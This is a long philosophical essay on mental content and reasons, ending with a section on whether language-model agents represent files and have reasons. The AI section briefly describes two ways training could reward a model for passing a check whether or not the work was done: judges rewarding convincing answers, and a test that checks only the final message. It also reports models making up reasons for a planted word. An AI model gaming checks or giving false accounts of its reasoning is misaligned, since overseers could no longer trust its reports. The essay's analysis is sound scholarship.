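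Robert Williams disagrees with both claims about consciousness. In *Reply to Critics* (2021), he considers a case like Swampman's, in which an exact copy of a woman called Sally comes into being by chance. According to Williams, having the experience that Sally has when she sees a tomato would give the copy no reason to believe that anything red and round is there. He borrows from Alvin Plantinga the idea that reasons for belief arise only within a properly working system whose function is to produce true beliefs. The copy has no history, so none of its parts has a function. On this account, a suitable history is necessary for perceptual content and for having reasons.

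### Content as the most reasonable interpretation

Williams has a further proposal about belief, which makes reasons part of what fixes content. He develops an idea that David Lewis published in 1974 under the name "radical interpretation". Buchanan and Dogramaci, in *Representation and Rationality*, give the version that Lewis, Williams and Pautz share. We begin with a person's evidence and with how they are disposed to act. We then consider every possible way of assigning beliefs and desires to them. The correct assignment is the one that makes them most reasonable overall, taking account of two things:

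- how well the beliefs fit the evidence;
- how well the actions serve the desires, given the beliefs.

An assignment might do well on one of these and badly on the other. Lewis, Williams and Pautz don't give a formula for combining them, and Lewis suggests that in close cases there may be no fact about which of two assignments is correct.

Pautz illustrates the theory with an early human who has no language and steps aside when someone throws a rock at her. The obvious interpretation is that she believes the rock is coming towards her and wants to avoid being hit. But we could also say that she believes it is moving away, wants it to hit her, and thinks that stepping aside will magically make it turn round. Her action makes sense on both interpretations, but on the second she has a belief that goes against her evidence and a desire for severe pain, so the first makes her more reasonable.

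The example shows why Williams needs more than consistency. The strange beliefs and desires fit together, so he can exclude them only by considering whether the person has good reasons for them. He calls this requirement "substantive rationality". Neither he nor Sellars tries to explain facts about good reasons in other terms, but Williams uses these facts to explain content.

The three philosophers disagree about what the evidence is. Lewis described it in purely physical terms. Pautz identifies it with conscious experience, which he doesn't try to reduce to anything else. Williams uses Neander's theory of perception, so his early human's evidence includes the fact that her visual state has the function of occurring when something moves towards her.

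A person's beliefs must depend on their internal states as well as on their evidence and behaviour. Otherwise, Blockhead would share those beliefs. Blockhead is an imaginary machine that behaves just as the person would, but chooses each response from an enormous list prepared in advance. Williams avoids this result by assigning contents to separate internal states according to what those states usually do. Blockhead lacks the right internal states, so it doesn't have the beliefs.

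### Two objections to radical interpretation

Buchanan and Dogramaci object that reasonableness is either too loose to determine what people believe or so strict that it makes everyone perfectly rational. They imagine Karl, who has found a couple of green emeralds in a quarry. Many philosophers think that evidence sometimes permits more than one response, a view known as permissivism. If they are right, Karl might reasonably believe that the next emerald will be green or withhold judgment.

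A bold Karl might believe it and a cautious Karl might not, though both go looking for the emerald. The bold one goes because he loves green emeralds and expects to find one. The cautious one loves both green and blue emeralds, and goes partly because this one might be blue. Buchanan and Dogramaci think the two could have the same evidence and be disposed to act in all the same ways. Both are reasonable, so the theory can't explain why they have different beliefs.

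The alternative is that any body of evidence makes only one set of beliefs reasonable. We should then assign Karl exactly those beliefs. Whatever he does, we can also assign him desires that make his actions sensible, so he comes out perfectly rational, which real people are not. Williams and Lewis could reply that some desires are unreasonable in themselves, and both mention wanting a saucer of mud for no further reason. But a preference for green emeralds over blue ones isn't unreasonable in this way, and they would have to assign people a great many unreasonable desires to account for ordinary human failings.

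Williams's requirement about internal states may help him here. Perhaps the bold Karl has an inner state that plays the role of a belief and has the content that the next emerald is green, while the cautious Karl has no such state. Williams could then distinguish them even if they always behaved alike. He could also allow for irrational beliefs, since a state that gets its content from its usual role might occur when the evidence is against that content.

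Pautz thinks this allows for too much irrationality. Suppose a pebble just once causes a state in Sally that lions have always caused, and the state makes her reach for the pebble. Williams's theory seems to imply that for a moment she secretly believes a lion is there, which Pautz finds impossible. In his reply, Williams also gives up the claim that every possible believer must have a separate state for each belief. He can still apply the requirement to people, if their brains are organised that way. But the difference between the two Karls would then depend as much on what is going on inside them as on what it is reasonable for them to believe.

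Imogen Dickie raises a different problem, concerning how a thought comes to be about a particular thing. Williams excludes bizarre interpretations of Sally's concept of red by arguing that bizarre properties don't feature in good explanations. If she reasons from what she sees to the best explanation, she is therefore more reasonable if her concept refers to redness. Dickie imagines a world in which a demon with a tennis racquet hits balls in whatever direction it likes. By chance, all the red balls Sally sees turn upwards, and she concludes that all red balls do. Redness explains nothing in this world, so interpreting her concept as redness doesn't seem to make her any more reasonable. Yet she can surely watch one of these balls and think about it.

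Williams replies that Sally's conclusion is false but still reasonable. An explanation can be good without being true if it is simple, fits what she has seen and uses the right kind of property. He recognises that Dickie might say redness isn't the right kind of property in a world where it explains nothing. He answers that the demon's world is abnormal, and that a way of forming beliefs needs to be reliable only in normal worlds. This protects his account but makes Sally's reasons depend on which worlds count as normal. Causal theories of content faced a similar difficulty over which conditions counted as normal.

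Williams says that he has answered only this example, not Dickie's general claim that something can block a person's response to reasons without affecting what their thoughts are about. Dickie's theory also connects what a belief is about with how it is justified. In *Is Dickie's Account of Aboutness-Fixing Explanatory?*, Pepp discusses the worry that this connection makes Dickie's explanation circular.

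### The argument for a real contrast

These disputes leave room for a fairly simple argument that content fixed by use is not enough for giving reasons:

1. A representation gives an agent a reason only if its content is available for the agent to use in reasoning.
2. When a part of the agent uses a representation, this can fix its content without making the content available to the agent.
3. Therefore a representation can have content fixed by use and give the agent no reason.

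The first premise is about reasons that an agent has and can act on. Thomson's light switch doesn't count against it, because the danger to the neighbour is a reason that nobody has yet. An externalist might object that a reliable process can justify a belief even if the believer knows nothing about the process. But the believer still has the belief and can reason with it. Only the process is hidden, and the externalist needn't say that every state in it is one of the believer's reasons.

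Cao would resist the second premise, since she thinks only a whole organism can consume representations about the world. Even if she is right, the claim that use is enough still fails, because a whole animal can respond to something without reasoning about it, as a person does when they duck before noticing a ball.

The conclusion also doesn't imply that there are two kinds of content. A letter in a locked drawer means the same as it would on a desk, but it gives its owner no reason to act until they read it. Similarly, use might fix a single content, which may or may not then become available.

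### Blindsight

Blindsight seems to be a real case of content that isn't available. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described a man, D.B., who had lost part of his visual cortex in an operation. He said he saw nothing in much of the left half of his visual field. But when they asked him to point to lights there, or to guess whether a line was vertical or horizontal, he did far better than chance. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues reported that T.N., who had gone blind after two strokes, walked down a corridor full of obstacles without hitting any.

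Some state in T.N.'s brain presumably registered where the obstacles were, and the system that controlled his walking used it. On a theory like Millikan's, the state could represent a box on the left and would be wrong if there was no box. The box explains why T.N. moved to the right, but it wasn't his reason, since he wasn't aware of it.

If D.B. learned from the experimenters that his guesses were usually right, he would have a good reason to believe that the line was vertical. But the reason would be that he had guessed "vertical" and that his guesses were reliable. His visual state would have produced the guess without giving him the reason directly.

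Ned Block imagined a "super-blindsighter" who has learned to guess without prompting. The thought that there is an X on the left comes to him, and he trusts it, though he has no experience of seeing an X. This content is available to him for reasoning. Those who think justification comes from conscious experience would say that his vision gives him no reason to believe it, while others would say that availability is enough. So blindsight supports a contrast between use and availability, but it doesn't settle whether a content must be conscious to be available.

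Ian Phillips doubts that real blindsight patients lack conscious vision. He argues that they may have very faint experiences that they are reluctant to call seeing. If he is right, blindsight is a weaker example than it appears. The argument could then rely on early visual processing instead, since people don't normally experience processes such as the comparison of images from the two eyes.

### The honeybee

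The honeybee that flies to remembered flowers after smelling their scent in the hive is a harder case. Its scent state helps determine where the whole bee goes, so it isn't confined to one part of the bee. Rewards can change the response, so the bee can also respond in some way to evidence that the flowers have run out. The bee seems to meet all three requirements in a limited sense.

Whether a bee acts for a reason depends on what acting for a reason requires. Many philosophers think you must see something in favour of what you are doing. Warren Quinn illustrated this with a man who has an urge to turn on every radio he sees but sees nothing good in doing it. The man doesn't seem to have a reason to turn them on. If seeing something in favour of an action requires the concept of a reason, a bee can't do it. But young children and many animals probably can't either, and the Stanford Encyclopedia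 of Philosophy notes that some philosophers count this against the requirement. Bielecka and Miłkowski require much less. They count an agent as rational if it chooses suitable means to its goals, whether or not it thinks about them.

Williams's example of a shepherd without language falls between these standards. The shepherd watches sheep enter a pen and closes the gate after the eleventh. Williams thinks the shepherd wants exactly eleven sheep in the pen, because this desire would change as the flock changed, whereas a "hardwired subpersonal tic" would not. A bee is flexible in some of the same ways, but it probably uses the information from a scent for far fewer purposes than the shepherd could use the number of sheep. The scent seems to give the bee something like a reason to fly to the flowers, even if the bee can't consider whether the reason is a good one.

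D.B. can think about reasons, but he doesn't use his visual state in that thinking. The bee uses its scent state in whatever decision-making it is capable of, though it probably can't think about reasons.

### Whether the difference is only in the consumer

This suggests that a representation may give an agent a reason when the agent's reasoning system uses it. T.N.'s visual state guided his legs but didn't reach that system. If it had, he would have known about the box. If so, use is enough to explain reasons, because a representation's being available to the agent is just its being used by the system that reasons.

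The proposal explains blindsight well, and it allows for degrees, because a bee's decision-making may be a simple version of ours. But we need to identify the system that reasons. Defining it as the system that treats contents as reasons assumes what we wanted to explain. We could instead describe it causally, as a system that combines information from many sources and controls the behaviour of the whole agent. A Sellarsian would ask why a content that affects such a system should count in favour of anything. The orange butterfly's poison is a good reason for the bird to avoid it, but a description of the bird's wiring doesn't explain why that reason is a good one.

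The same alarm state meant "predator" in one imaginary species and "shade" in another, because different systems used it. If the systems that use a state fix its content, then a state used by both the legs and the reasoning system might mean something different to each. This difference needn't be a serious problem, because we could say that a person's reasons depend only on what the state means to the reasoning system.

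But Millikan's recipe is hard to apply to that system. In *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2021), Williams gives the example of Sally, who believes on good evidence that her garden wall will still be standing tomorrow. The wall falls down, but nothing in Sally's mind has malfunctioned. Harry wants world peace and doesn't get it, since his influence is limited, but his desire is working properly. Beliefs and desires don't seem to have the simple functions of a sensor or a motor command. Teleosemanticists hope to find more complicated functions for them, but Williams thinks we should explain them differently.

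### Williams's layered view

Williams divides representation into three layers. In the first, function fixes the content of perceptual states and of the states that control movement. Perceptual states represent whatever they have the function of responding to. In the second, these two kinds of state provide the evidence and actions for radical interpretation, which fixes the content of beliefs and desires. In the third, people give words their meanings through conventions that connect sentences with what they believe.

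This view accepts the contrast between use and reasons and explains how they are related. Williams thinks that the metal strip in a thermostat represents the temperature because its function is to bend in response to it. The thermostat has no beliefs, so the strip's content gives it no reasons. Sally's perceptual states also have functions, but we can interpret her beliefs and actions as more or less reasonable, so the content of those states counts as her evidence. A belief has the content that makes best sense of the person's reasons, so we don't need a further explanation of how its content is connected to reasons.

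It is hard to say which perceptual states count as evidence. The state that guided T.N. past the box had the function of responding to obstacles, so it seems to be perceptual on Williams's account. If it was part of his evidence, then on the most reasonable interpretation he either believed there was a box or was unreasonable not to. Neither seems right. If it wasn't part of his evidence, something other than function must explain why.

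Pautz has an answer, because he thinks evidence comes from conscious experience. Williams could adopt it, and Pautz notes that he is open to other ways of filling in the theory. But consciousness would then help fix what people believe, and Williams admits that he has no theory of consciousness. He could instead appeal to Plantinga and say that a state counts as evidence only if it belongs to a system whose function is to produce true beliefs. The pathways that guided T.N.'s walking may have evolved to control movement, in which case their states wouldn't count. This fits Williams's theory better, but it requires the brain to have separate systems for forming beliefs and guiding movement. If a single visual state had both functions and an injury cut it off only from belief, its functions would stay the same, but the person could no longer use it as a reason.

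## What artificial agents represent, and whether it gives them reasons

Williams's thermostat can represent the temperature, but it has no reasons for what it does. Artificial agents built on language models are harder to judge, because they produce what looks like reasoning in English. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A series of layers transforms these vectors, and the last layer gives a probability for every token that could come next. In pre-training, the first stage of training, engineers adjust the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next in existing text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether the vectors in such a model could be about anything beyond the text.

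A language-model agent is a language model with software around it. Some of the model's output is tool calls, which are commands such as "list this folder". The software runs these commands and adds the results to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished.

### Four possible users of one state

Suppose someone asks an agent to add a line to a file called notes.txt, or to create the file if it doesn't exist. The agent lists the folder, and the name appears in the listing. A pattern of activity, F, then occurs in the model's middle layers that would not have occurred if the name had been missing. When researchers remove F, the agent tries to create the file instead of opening it. F is clearly used downstream, but its content depends on which downstream system we take to be its consumer.

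The nearest candidates are the model's later layers, which turn F into probabilities for the next token. If only pre-training has shaped these layers, they have succeeded when they predicted text well. On Millikan's recipe, F would then be about text and mean roughly that the name is in the listing. Butlin's condition requires the mechanism sensitive to F to be separate from the mechanism that generates the output. The two may well be separate, since the model can produce the word "open" in many other situations, but only a study of the particular model could show this.

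The software that carries out tool calls receives a line of text, such as a command to open notes.txt, and never receives F. Its designers gave it the function of doing what the line commands, so the content it fixes is directive and belongs to the command. If the file has disappeared, the software returns an error message, and it has then worked properly even though it hasn't carried out the command.

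Cao would look to the agent as a whole. If engineers trained the agent by rewarding it for finished tasks, then opening the file when F occurred led to success because the file was there. On this view, F means that notes.txt is on the disk. But it isn't obvious what the whole agent is. In a 2026 blog post looking back on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether content belongs to the model, to the temporary state of the model and its software together, to a planning module, or to a loop of tool use that extends over time. They suggest that different components might acquire content through different histories. A related paper, listed under Butlin's name on PhilPeople, an index of philosophical work, is about which entity would have the mind if a language model had one. The candidates are, roughly, a single running copy of the model and the persona that the model takes on.

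Finally, there are human readers. If the agent writes "notes.txt exists", the sentence means what it does in English, whatever goes on inside the model. A researcher who finds F and labels it "file exists" is also a reader, and Bickhard warns that a meaning assigned by users, designers or observers is a meaning only for them. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, gives the example of a rock hanging from a tree at an Australian club, with a sign telling people that it is raining if the rock is wet and windy if the rock is swinging. The rock carries information about the weather, but only people use that information.

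Now suppose that another program deletes notes.txt just after the agent has listed the folder, so F still occurs although there is no file.

| User | What it receives | Content | After the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later layers, shaped only by text prediction | F | The name is in the listing | Correct |
| Software that carries out tool calls | A command | Open notes.txt | Not carried out |
| Whole agent, trained on finished tasks | F, through its effects on what the agent does | The file is on the disk | False |
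| Human reader | A sentence | The file exists | False |

Only the later layers and the whole agent use F itself, and whether F is now correct depends on which of the two we judge it by. Examining F more closely can't settle the matter, because its physical properties and immediate effects are the same either way, and the difference lies in what past training rewarded.

There is also some choice about which features of the activity carry the content. A vector can vary in thousands of ways, but the later layers may respond to only a few of them. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, therefore distinguishes the number of dimensions along which a medium can vary from the number that computational operations are sensitive to when they use it to represent something. If F is a shift in one direction in the space of possible vectors, a shift in another direction might make no difference to whether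 the agent opens the file. According to Sprevak and Fallon, Mallory also thinks we shouldn't look for a single kind of vehicle. Individual units might carry some contents, while patterns of activity or whole regions of the space carry others.

### Whether training can supply a function

An older form of the doubt about language models is Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem. In 1990 he imagined trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition would lead to more symbols and never to the things they stand for. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the problem a modern version, in which a clever octopus taps an underwater telegraph cable between castaways on two islands. It learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and starts to answer them. Bender and Koller think it would fail if a castaway asked how to build a coconut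 catapult, because it has never come across a coconut. Coelho Mollo and Millière suppose instead that the castaways might never notice the change. Even then, the octopus's messages about coconuts seem to mean something only to the people who read them.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the states of at least some language models have content that doesn't depend on interpreters. Drawing on theories like Millikan's and Shea's, they set two conditions for such content. A state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have the function of carrying that information because training selected it for doing so.

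They think models easily meet the information condition. People wrote the training text, and what they wrote depends partly on how the world is. The model's connection with the world is indirect, but so is most people's connection with enriched uranium, which they can still think and talk about. The model depends on people for its content as a student depends on teachers, which is different from depending on a reader to interpret its states.

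The function condition is harder to meet. For each token in the training text, pre-training tries to reduce the quantity

loss = −log₂ P(actual next token | the text before it)

A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit, and one that gives it 0.9 has a loss of about 0.15 bits. The formula for this loss includes only tokens and their probabilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that predicting tokens is the model's *proximate* function, but argue that training can also give its states an *ultimate* function that involves the world.

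Their main evidence is the later stage of training, in which engineers adjust the model to fit human preferences. In a simplified example, judges compare pairs of answers and choose the one with more truth and fewer falsehoods. Engineers then make the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less so. This strengthens the internal states that help produce true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world, not on patterns in text. The model doesn't have to be perfectly reliable, since a state can have a function and sometimes fail to perform it.

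A difficulty is that judges can reward only what they believe to be true. Suppose that in 100 comparisons they pick the more accurate answer 90 times and a merely more convincing answer 10 times. Training reinforces the model in all 100 cases. In the animal's alarm example, every benefit came from escaping a real predator, so the false alarms contributed nothing to the explanation. Here the mistaken choices also contribute, so tracking what a judge will accept explains the model's success more completely than tracking what is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that engineers designed the procedure to promote truth, and that an artefact's function depends partly on its design. That would give the states a function involving the world, but the function would rest more on the engineers' purposes than on what the training selected for.

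The file agent can avoid this difficulty. Suppose an automatic test checks notes.txt for the new line after each training run and rewards the agent only if the line is there. The reward then doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, and the presence of the file helps explain why opening it succeeded. Even Neander's stricter theory might then allow F to be about the file. The file causes the listing, and training favoured responding to the listing as a means of responding to the file, much as selection favoured responding to light as a means of responding to objects. But if the test checked only the agent's final message, training would favour messages that passed the test, whether or not the file had changed. So two agents could have very similar internal states with different contents because engineers scored them differently.

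### Content from text alone

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training alone is sometimes enough. People can describe the same situation in a vast number of ways, so a model can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising the descriptions. Training would therefore favour states that track situations.

The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on records of moves in the game Othello. They did not give it the rules or a picture of the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found directions in the model's activity that encode whether each square is empty, holds a piece belonging to the player about to move, or holds an opponent's piece. When they changed the activity to encode an opponent's piece as the player's own, the model predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board.

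This is good evidence that the model uses an internal record of the board, but weaker evidence that the record is about something outside the text. In Othello the moves so far completely determine the position, so a state that tracks the board would always match one that summarises the moves. A folder listing, by contrast, can fail to match the disk, as happens when another program deletes a file. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves stress that games are special because they have fixed pieces and explicit rules, and they expect pre-training to produce content about the world only in limited domains.

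Coelho Mollo and Millière also consider trained models that learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, such as matching colour words to numerical colour codes. Some researchers think the model carries out a kind of optimisation while it processes the prompt, and Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that this could select patterns of activity for doing a task that involves the world. But a pattern that lasts for a single pass through the model hasn't persisted because of past success. The file agent gets something closer to feedback when it tries to open a missing file, receives an error message and creates the file instead. Its connections haven't changed, so it has corrected its behaviour within one task but hasn't yet acquired a new function.

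The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that preference training is too marginal to make the difference between having content and lacking it, since models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is a poor guide to having content, because many simple animals have states with content and a system could produce impressive text without any. A small amount of training could matter a great deal if it introduced a standard of success that depends on the world.

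Their account also implies that cameras and robot bodies don't automatically add to what a system represents. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and its standard of success concerns only that matching. SayCan joins a language model to a robot, but its engineers didn't train the language model on whether the robot's actions succeeded, so the body adds nothing to what the language model represents. A camera or body is more likely to make a difference in newer systems that learn from the results of their own movements.

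On this view, two models with identical parameters could differ in content because they were trained differently. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model that has had only pre-training but, by extraordinary luck, matches one that has also had preference training. The first model would lack whatever content the second got from preference training. As with Swampman, no test of what the two models can do would reveal the difference.

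### The case against

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that a connection with things in the world is what matters, but argues that the problem remains unsolved. Two readers of the 2026 blog post raise doubts. One says that meaning still comes from outside, through the people who write the training text, set the targets and interpret the results. The other, Wojciech Kryszak, points out that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour, and asks what the difference is.

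Kryszak's question raises the liberality problem again. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that the controller has very simple representations, as Williams accepts that the thermostat does. They could also add a condition like Butlin's or Ward's, but they would then have to show that language models meet it.

Other critics question whether a model's usefulness shows that its parts have content. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) argues that the evidence doesn't justify a general belief that a network's units, layers and connections represent individual aspects of what the network models. It allows at most that the network as a whole is like a highly idealised scientific model. Some particular states could still represent something, as researchers may have found in Othello-GPT. Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, concludes that talking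 to a chatbot is taking part in a fiction, in which the user's imagination plays a central role. That may describe the conversation well, but it fits the file agent less well, because the agent can change a file while nobody is reading.

According to Sprevak and Fallon, Nina Poth and Annika Schuster argue that the concept of representation used in AI differs fundamentally from those used in cognitive science and scientific modelling in what it implies about content, misrepresentation and use.

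In machine learning, as Landau and Keren explain, a representation is usually just an internal encoding of data that a model can use for some operation. In the file example, an engineer can call F an encoding of the listing without any view about whether it is also about the disk. After the deletion, F is still a good encoding of the listing, so the engineer needn't call it false. An encoding can also be useful to an engineer who feeds it into a different program, even if the original model never uses it. F could also be a representation in Millikan's sense, but we can't infer this from engineers calling it a representation.

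If F has content, English may not have a word for it. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in their blog post that models may divide up the world in ways that people don't. Suppose that training rewarded the agent only when it opened a file, and that it sometimes encountered files it had no permission to open. F might then come to track whether an attempt to open the file would succeed, rather than whether the file exists.

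### One circuit, two logical operations

Some philosophers think that even the question of what a computer computes has no answer until we bring in a user. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, illustrate the argument with a circuit that has two inputs and one output, each at either 0 or 5 volts:

| Input a | Input b | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V |
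| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V |

If 5 volts stands for "true", the output is true only when both inputs are true, so the circuit computes AND. If 0 volts stands for "true", the output is true when at least one input is true, so it computes OR. In symbols, the first reading gives min(a, b). Swapping the labels replaces each value x with 1 − x, and

1 − min(a, b) = max(1 − a, 1 − b)

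which is OR. The wiring is the same in both cases, so the argument concludes that the circuit is an AND gate or an OR gate only relative to a downstream user of its voltages.

The user can also be a device. Suppose the circuit's inputs come from two buttons that give 5 volts when pressed, and its output goes to a lock that opens at 5 volts. The lock opens only if both buttons are pressed, so we would naturally call the circuit an AND gate. If the inputs instead come from two fire detectors that drop to 0 volts when they detect a fire, and the output goes to a bell that rings at 0 volts, the bell rings if either detector responds. We would then naturally call the same circuit an OR gate.

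Saying that the bell stays silent when the first detector *and* the second find no fire describes the same arrangement in other words. Once the detectors and the bell determine which voltage goes with fire, describing the circuit with "AND" or "OR" makes no difference to what it registers about the world. The example therefore supports the claim that content depends on use, but it doesn't show that content depends on anyone's interpretation.

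This matters for theories that explain consciousness in terms of representation. If a state represented something only relative to an outside reader, two people could read the same machine differently, and whether it was conscious might depend on whose reading we used. Most people think consciousness doesn't depend on an observer in this way. Campero and colleagues conclude that the argument challenges theories that rely on representation but don't include downstream users. Such a theory could identify users inside the system, explain representation without them, or appeal to causal organisation. Lau's theory already has inner users, since the systems that form beliefs follow the discriminator's pointers. Campero and colleagues classify the argument as a significant challenge to consciousness in digital machines, but not as proof that it's impossible.

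### Goals that fit together

Suppose F does mean that notes.txt is on the disk. For F to give the agent a reason to open the file, the agent must be able to use that content in reasoning and give it up when the evidence contradicts it. The file agent seems to do something like this. It can combine the information that the file is there with an instruction not to overwrite anything, and it changes its plan when an error message shows that the file is gone.

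The agent may also write "notes.txt exists, so I'll open it". This is weak evidence on its own, because the explanation might have little to do with what produced the command. Researchers could check by changing F while keeping the listing the same. If the command changed but the explanation didn't, F would be guiding the agent much as T.N.'s visual state guided him past the box.

A reason must also belong to an agent. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards the results of behaviour, are agents, while systems trained only to match given answers are not. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, both kinds meet Dretske's criteria for agency because they learn to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs, but only reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output is good for. In *The agency in language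 agents*, Butlin raises the worry that it isn't obvious that language agents are agents, because they choose what to do by querying a language model.

Shea argues in *Representation and Agency* (2026) that an agent needs mechanisms that make its goals fit together reasonably well, a requirement that other accounts often omit. For example, someone at a buffet wants to eat and also wants their friends' respect. If their priority keeps switching between these goals, they will keep undoing what they have just done, however well they plan each step.

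On Dennett's approach, having goals already requires coherence. To have goals is to behave in a pattern that makes sense in terms of them, and incoherent behaviour has no such pattern. Realists think of goals as internal states with their own contents and identify each state separately, so their accounts don't guarantee that a system's goals will fit together. Shea therefore thinks realists must add a coherence requirement to their accounts of agency. He treats coherence as a matter of degree, and notes that systems need more of it as they get better at pursuing goals, because they have more ways to undermine themselves.

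Suppose the file agent is instructed to keep a folder tidy and to preserve the user's work. It deletes an old draft, restores it, then deletes it again. Each action serves one of its goals and might depend on accurate representations of the folder. But it is hard to say that the agent had a reason, all things considered, to delete the draft. An agent that consistently moved old drafts to an archive would be a better candidate for having such a reason for what it does.

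Coherence doesn't seem to be enough for having reasons, since a thermostat is coherent simply because it has only one goal. An incoherent agent can still have reasons, since Shea accepts that people are often incoherent. His coherence requirement helps us decide whether there is an agent who could have these reasons, but not whether a particular content is available to that agent.

*AI Assertion*, which Butlin co-wrote, suggests a more social requirement. To assert something, a system must produce outputs that have the function of describing, and other agents must be able to sanction the system. This is closer to Sellars's view that knowledge belongs to a practice of justifying what one says. The file agent's report that notes.txt exists could have the function of describing, but it is unclear what would count as sanctioning the agent.

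### Whether models represent their own states

People can also ask whether they should trust what they seem to see. This requires higher-order representations, which are representations of other representations. Sprevak and Fallon report that Butlin's 2026 paper finds prima facie, but not conclusive, evidence that language models have them.

A system can respond to a state without representing it. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* gives the example of a creature trained to make a sound when it sees red. It would behave the same way whether it was responding to a red apple or to a representation of its own experience of red. Similarly, engineers could train the file agent to write "I believe the file exists" whenever F occurs. F could produce the sentence directly, without any further state that represents F.

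A report can also be true without depending on the state it describes. People sometimes explain their own behaviour by guessing, as they would explain someone else's. *Introspection in LLMs* therefore counts a report as introspection only if the state and the representation of it are closely connected.

Planting a state in a model is a way to test for this connection. Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic reported experiments of this kind in 2025, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded a model's activity in response to a word and subtracted its average activity for other words. This gave a vector v for the concept. He then added the vector to the model's activity h during an unrelated conversation, with a chosen strength α:

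h′ = h + αv

Lindsey told the model in a prompt that researchers might plant a thought, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials when Lindsey planted it at the most effective layer and strength. In 100 trials with no planted thought, it never reported one. If its true false-alarm rate were above 3 per cent, it would complete 100 such trials without a false alarm less than 5 per cent of the time, so it is unlikely to have been guessing.

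In another experiment, Lindsey planted a concept while the model was reading an unrelated sentence. Models could often name the planted concept when he asked about their thoughts, and repeat the sentence when he asked about the text. This experiment comes closest to testing whether models can tell a planted state from their ordinary input. In a third experiment, he inserted an out-of-place word into the model's earlier answer and asked whether the model had meant it. Models usually called the word an accident. If he also planted the matching concept in the model's activity before that answer, they more often accepted the word as intended and sometimes made up a reason for it.

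These results show that some of a model's reports depend on its internal activity, since nothing in the text revealed the planted concept. The ability was unreliable, at least in models that newer ones have since replaced. The results don't establish that the model represents its own state as such, because it might detect that its activity is unusual and then name whatever concept is most active.

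Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that the "lightweight" account of introspection behind some of this research leaves out what is essential to introspection. On this account, a system introspects if it represents its own mental states in a way that can guide its behaviour. She also argues that it is unclear what such an ability would tell us about a model's other cognitive abilities or about consciousness.

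The ability may matter less for acting on reasons than it seems to. Othello's reason was about what he thought Desdemona had done, not about his own belief, and the file agent could likewise act on the presence of a file without representing F. Suppose researchers planted F when the file was missing. If the agent reasoned from F and tried to open the file, it would be like Alice waiting for the cancelled bus. If it detected that F was planted, it would have grounds to stop relying on F. So these experiments bear mainly on whether a model can question its reasons, and an agent might have reasons that it can't question. The made-up explanations in the third experiment suggest that an agent's account of its reasons may be false even when it has some.

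### Content, reasons and consciousness

Evidence that a system has states with content doesn't settle whether it has reasons or is conscious. Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly defend only a claim about content. They think a language model's states could represent things without understanding or knowing anything about them, as cells in the visual cortex do with edges.

Judging whether an artificial agent has reasons requires evidence about that agent. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* asks whether models have beliefs and desires, and treats whether they have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act as separate questions. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) answers several arguments that models have no mental states, and defends a modest willingness to attribute some. But rebutting an argument that models lack beliefs doesn't show that they are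 conscious.

What counts as evidence of consciousness depends on the theory. One proposed indicator, drawn from theories like Lau's, is a mechanism that distinguishes reliable perceptual representations from noise. *Searching for Phenomenal Consciousness in LLMs* examines whether current models have one. Finding one would be evidence of consciousness only to the extent that we accept the theory behind it. The file agent could open the right file for a good reason without this mechanism, and a model could have the mechanism without pursuing any goal.

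But the verdicts aren't completely independent. If only conscious individuals have reasons for belief, as some philosophers think, then an unconscious agent has none, however well it uses what its states represent. If a state only has to be available for reasoning to give an agent a reason, the file agent might have a reason to open notes.txt whether or not it is conscious.
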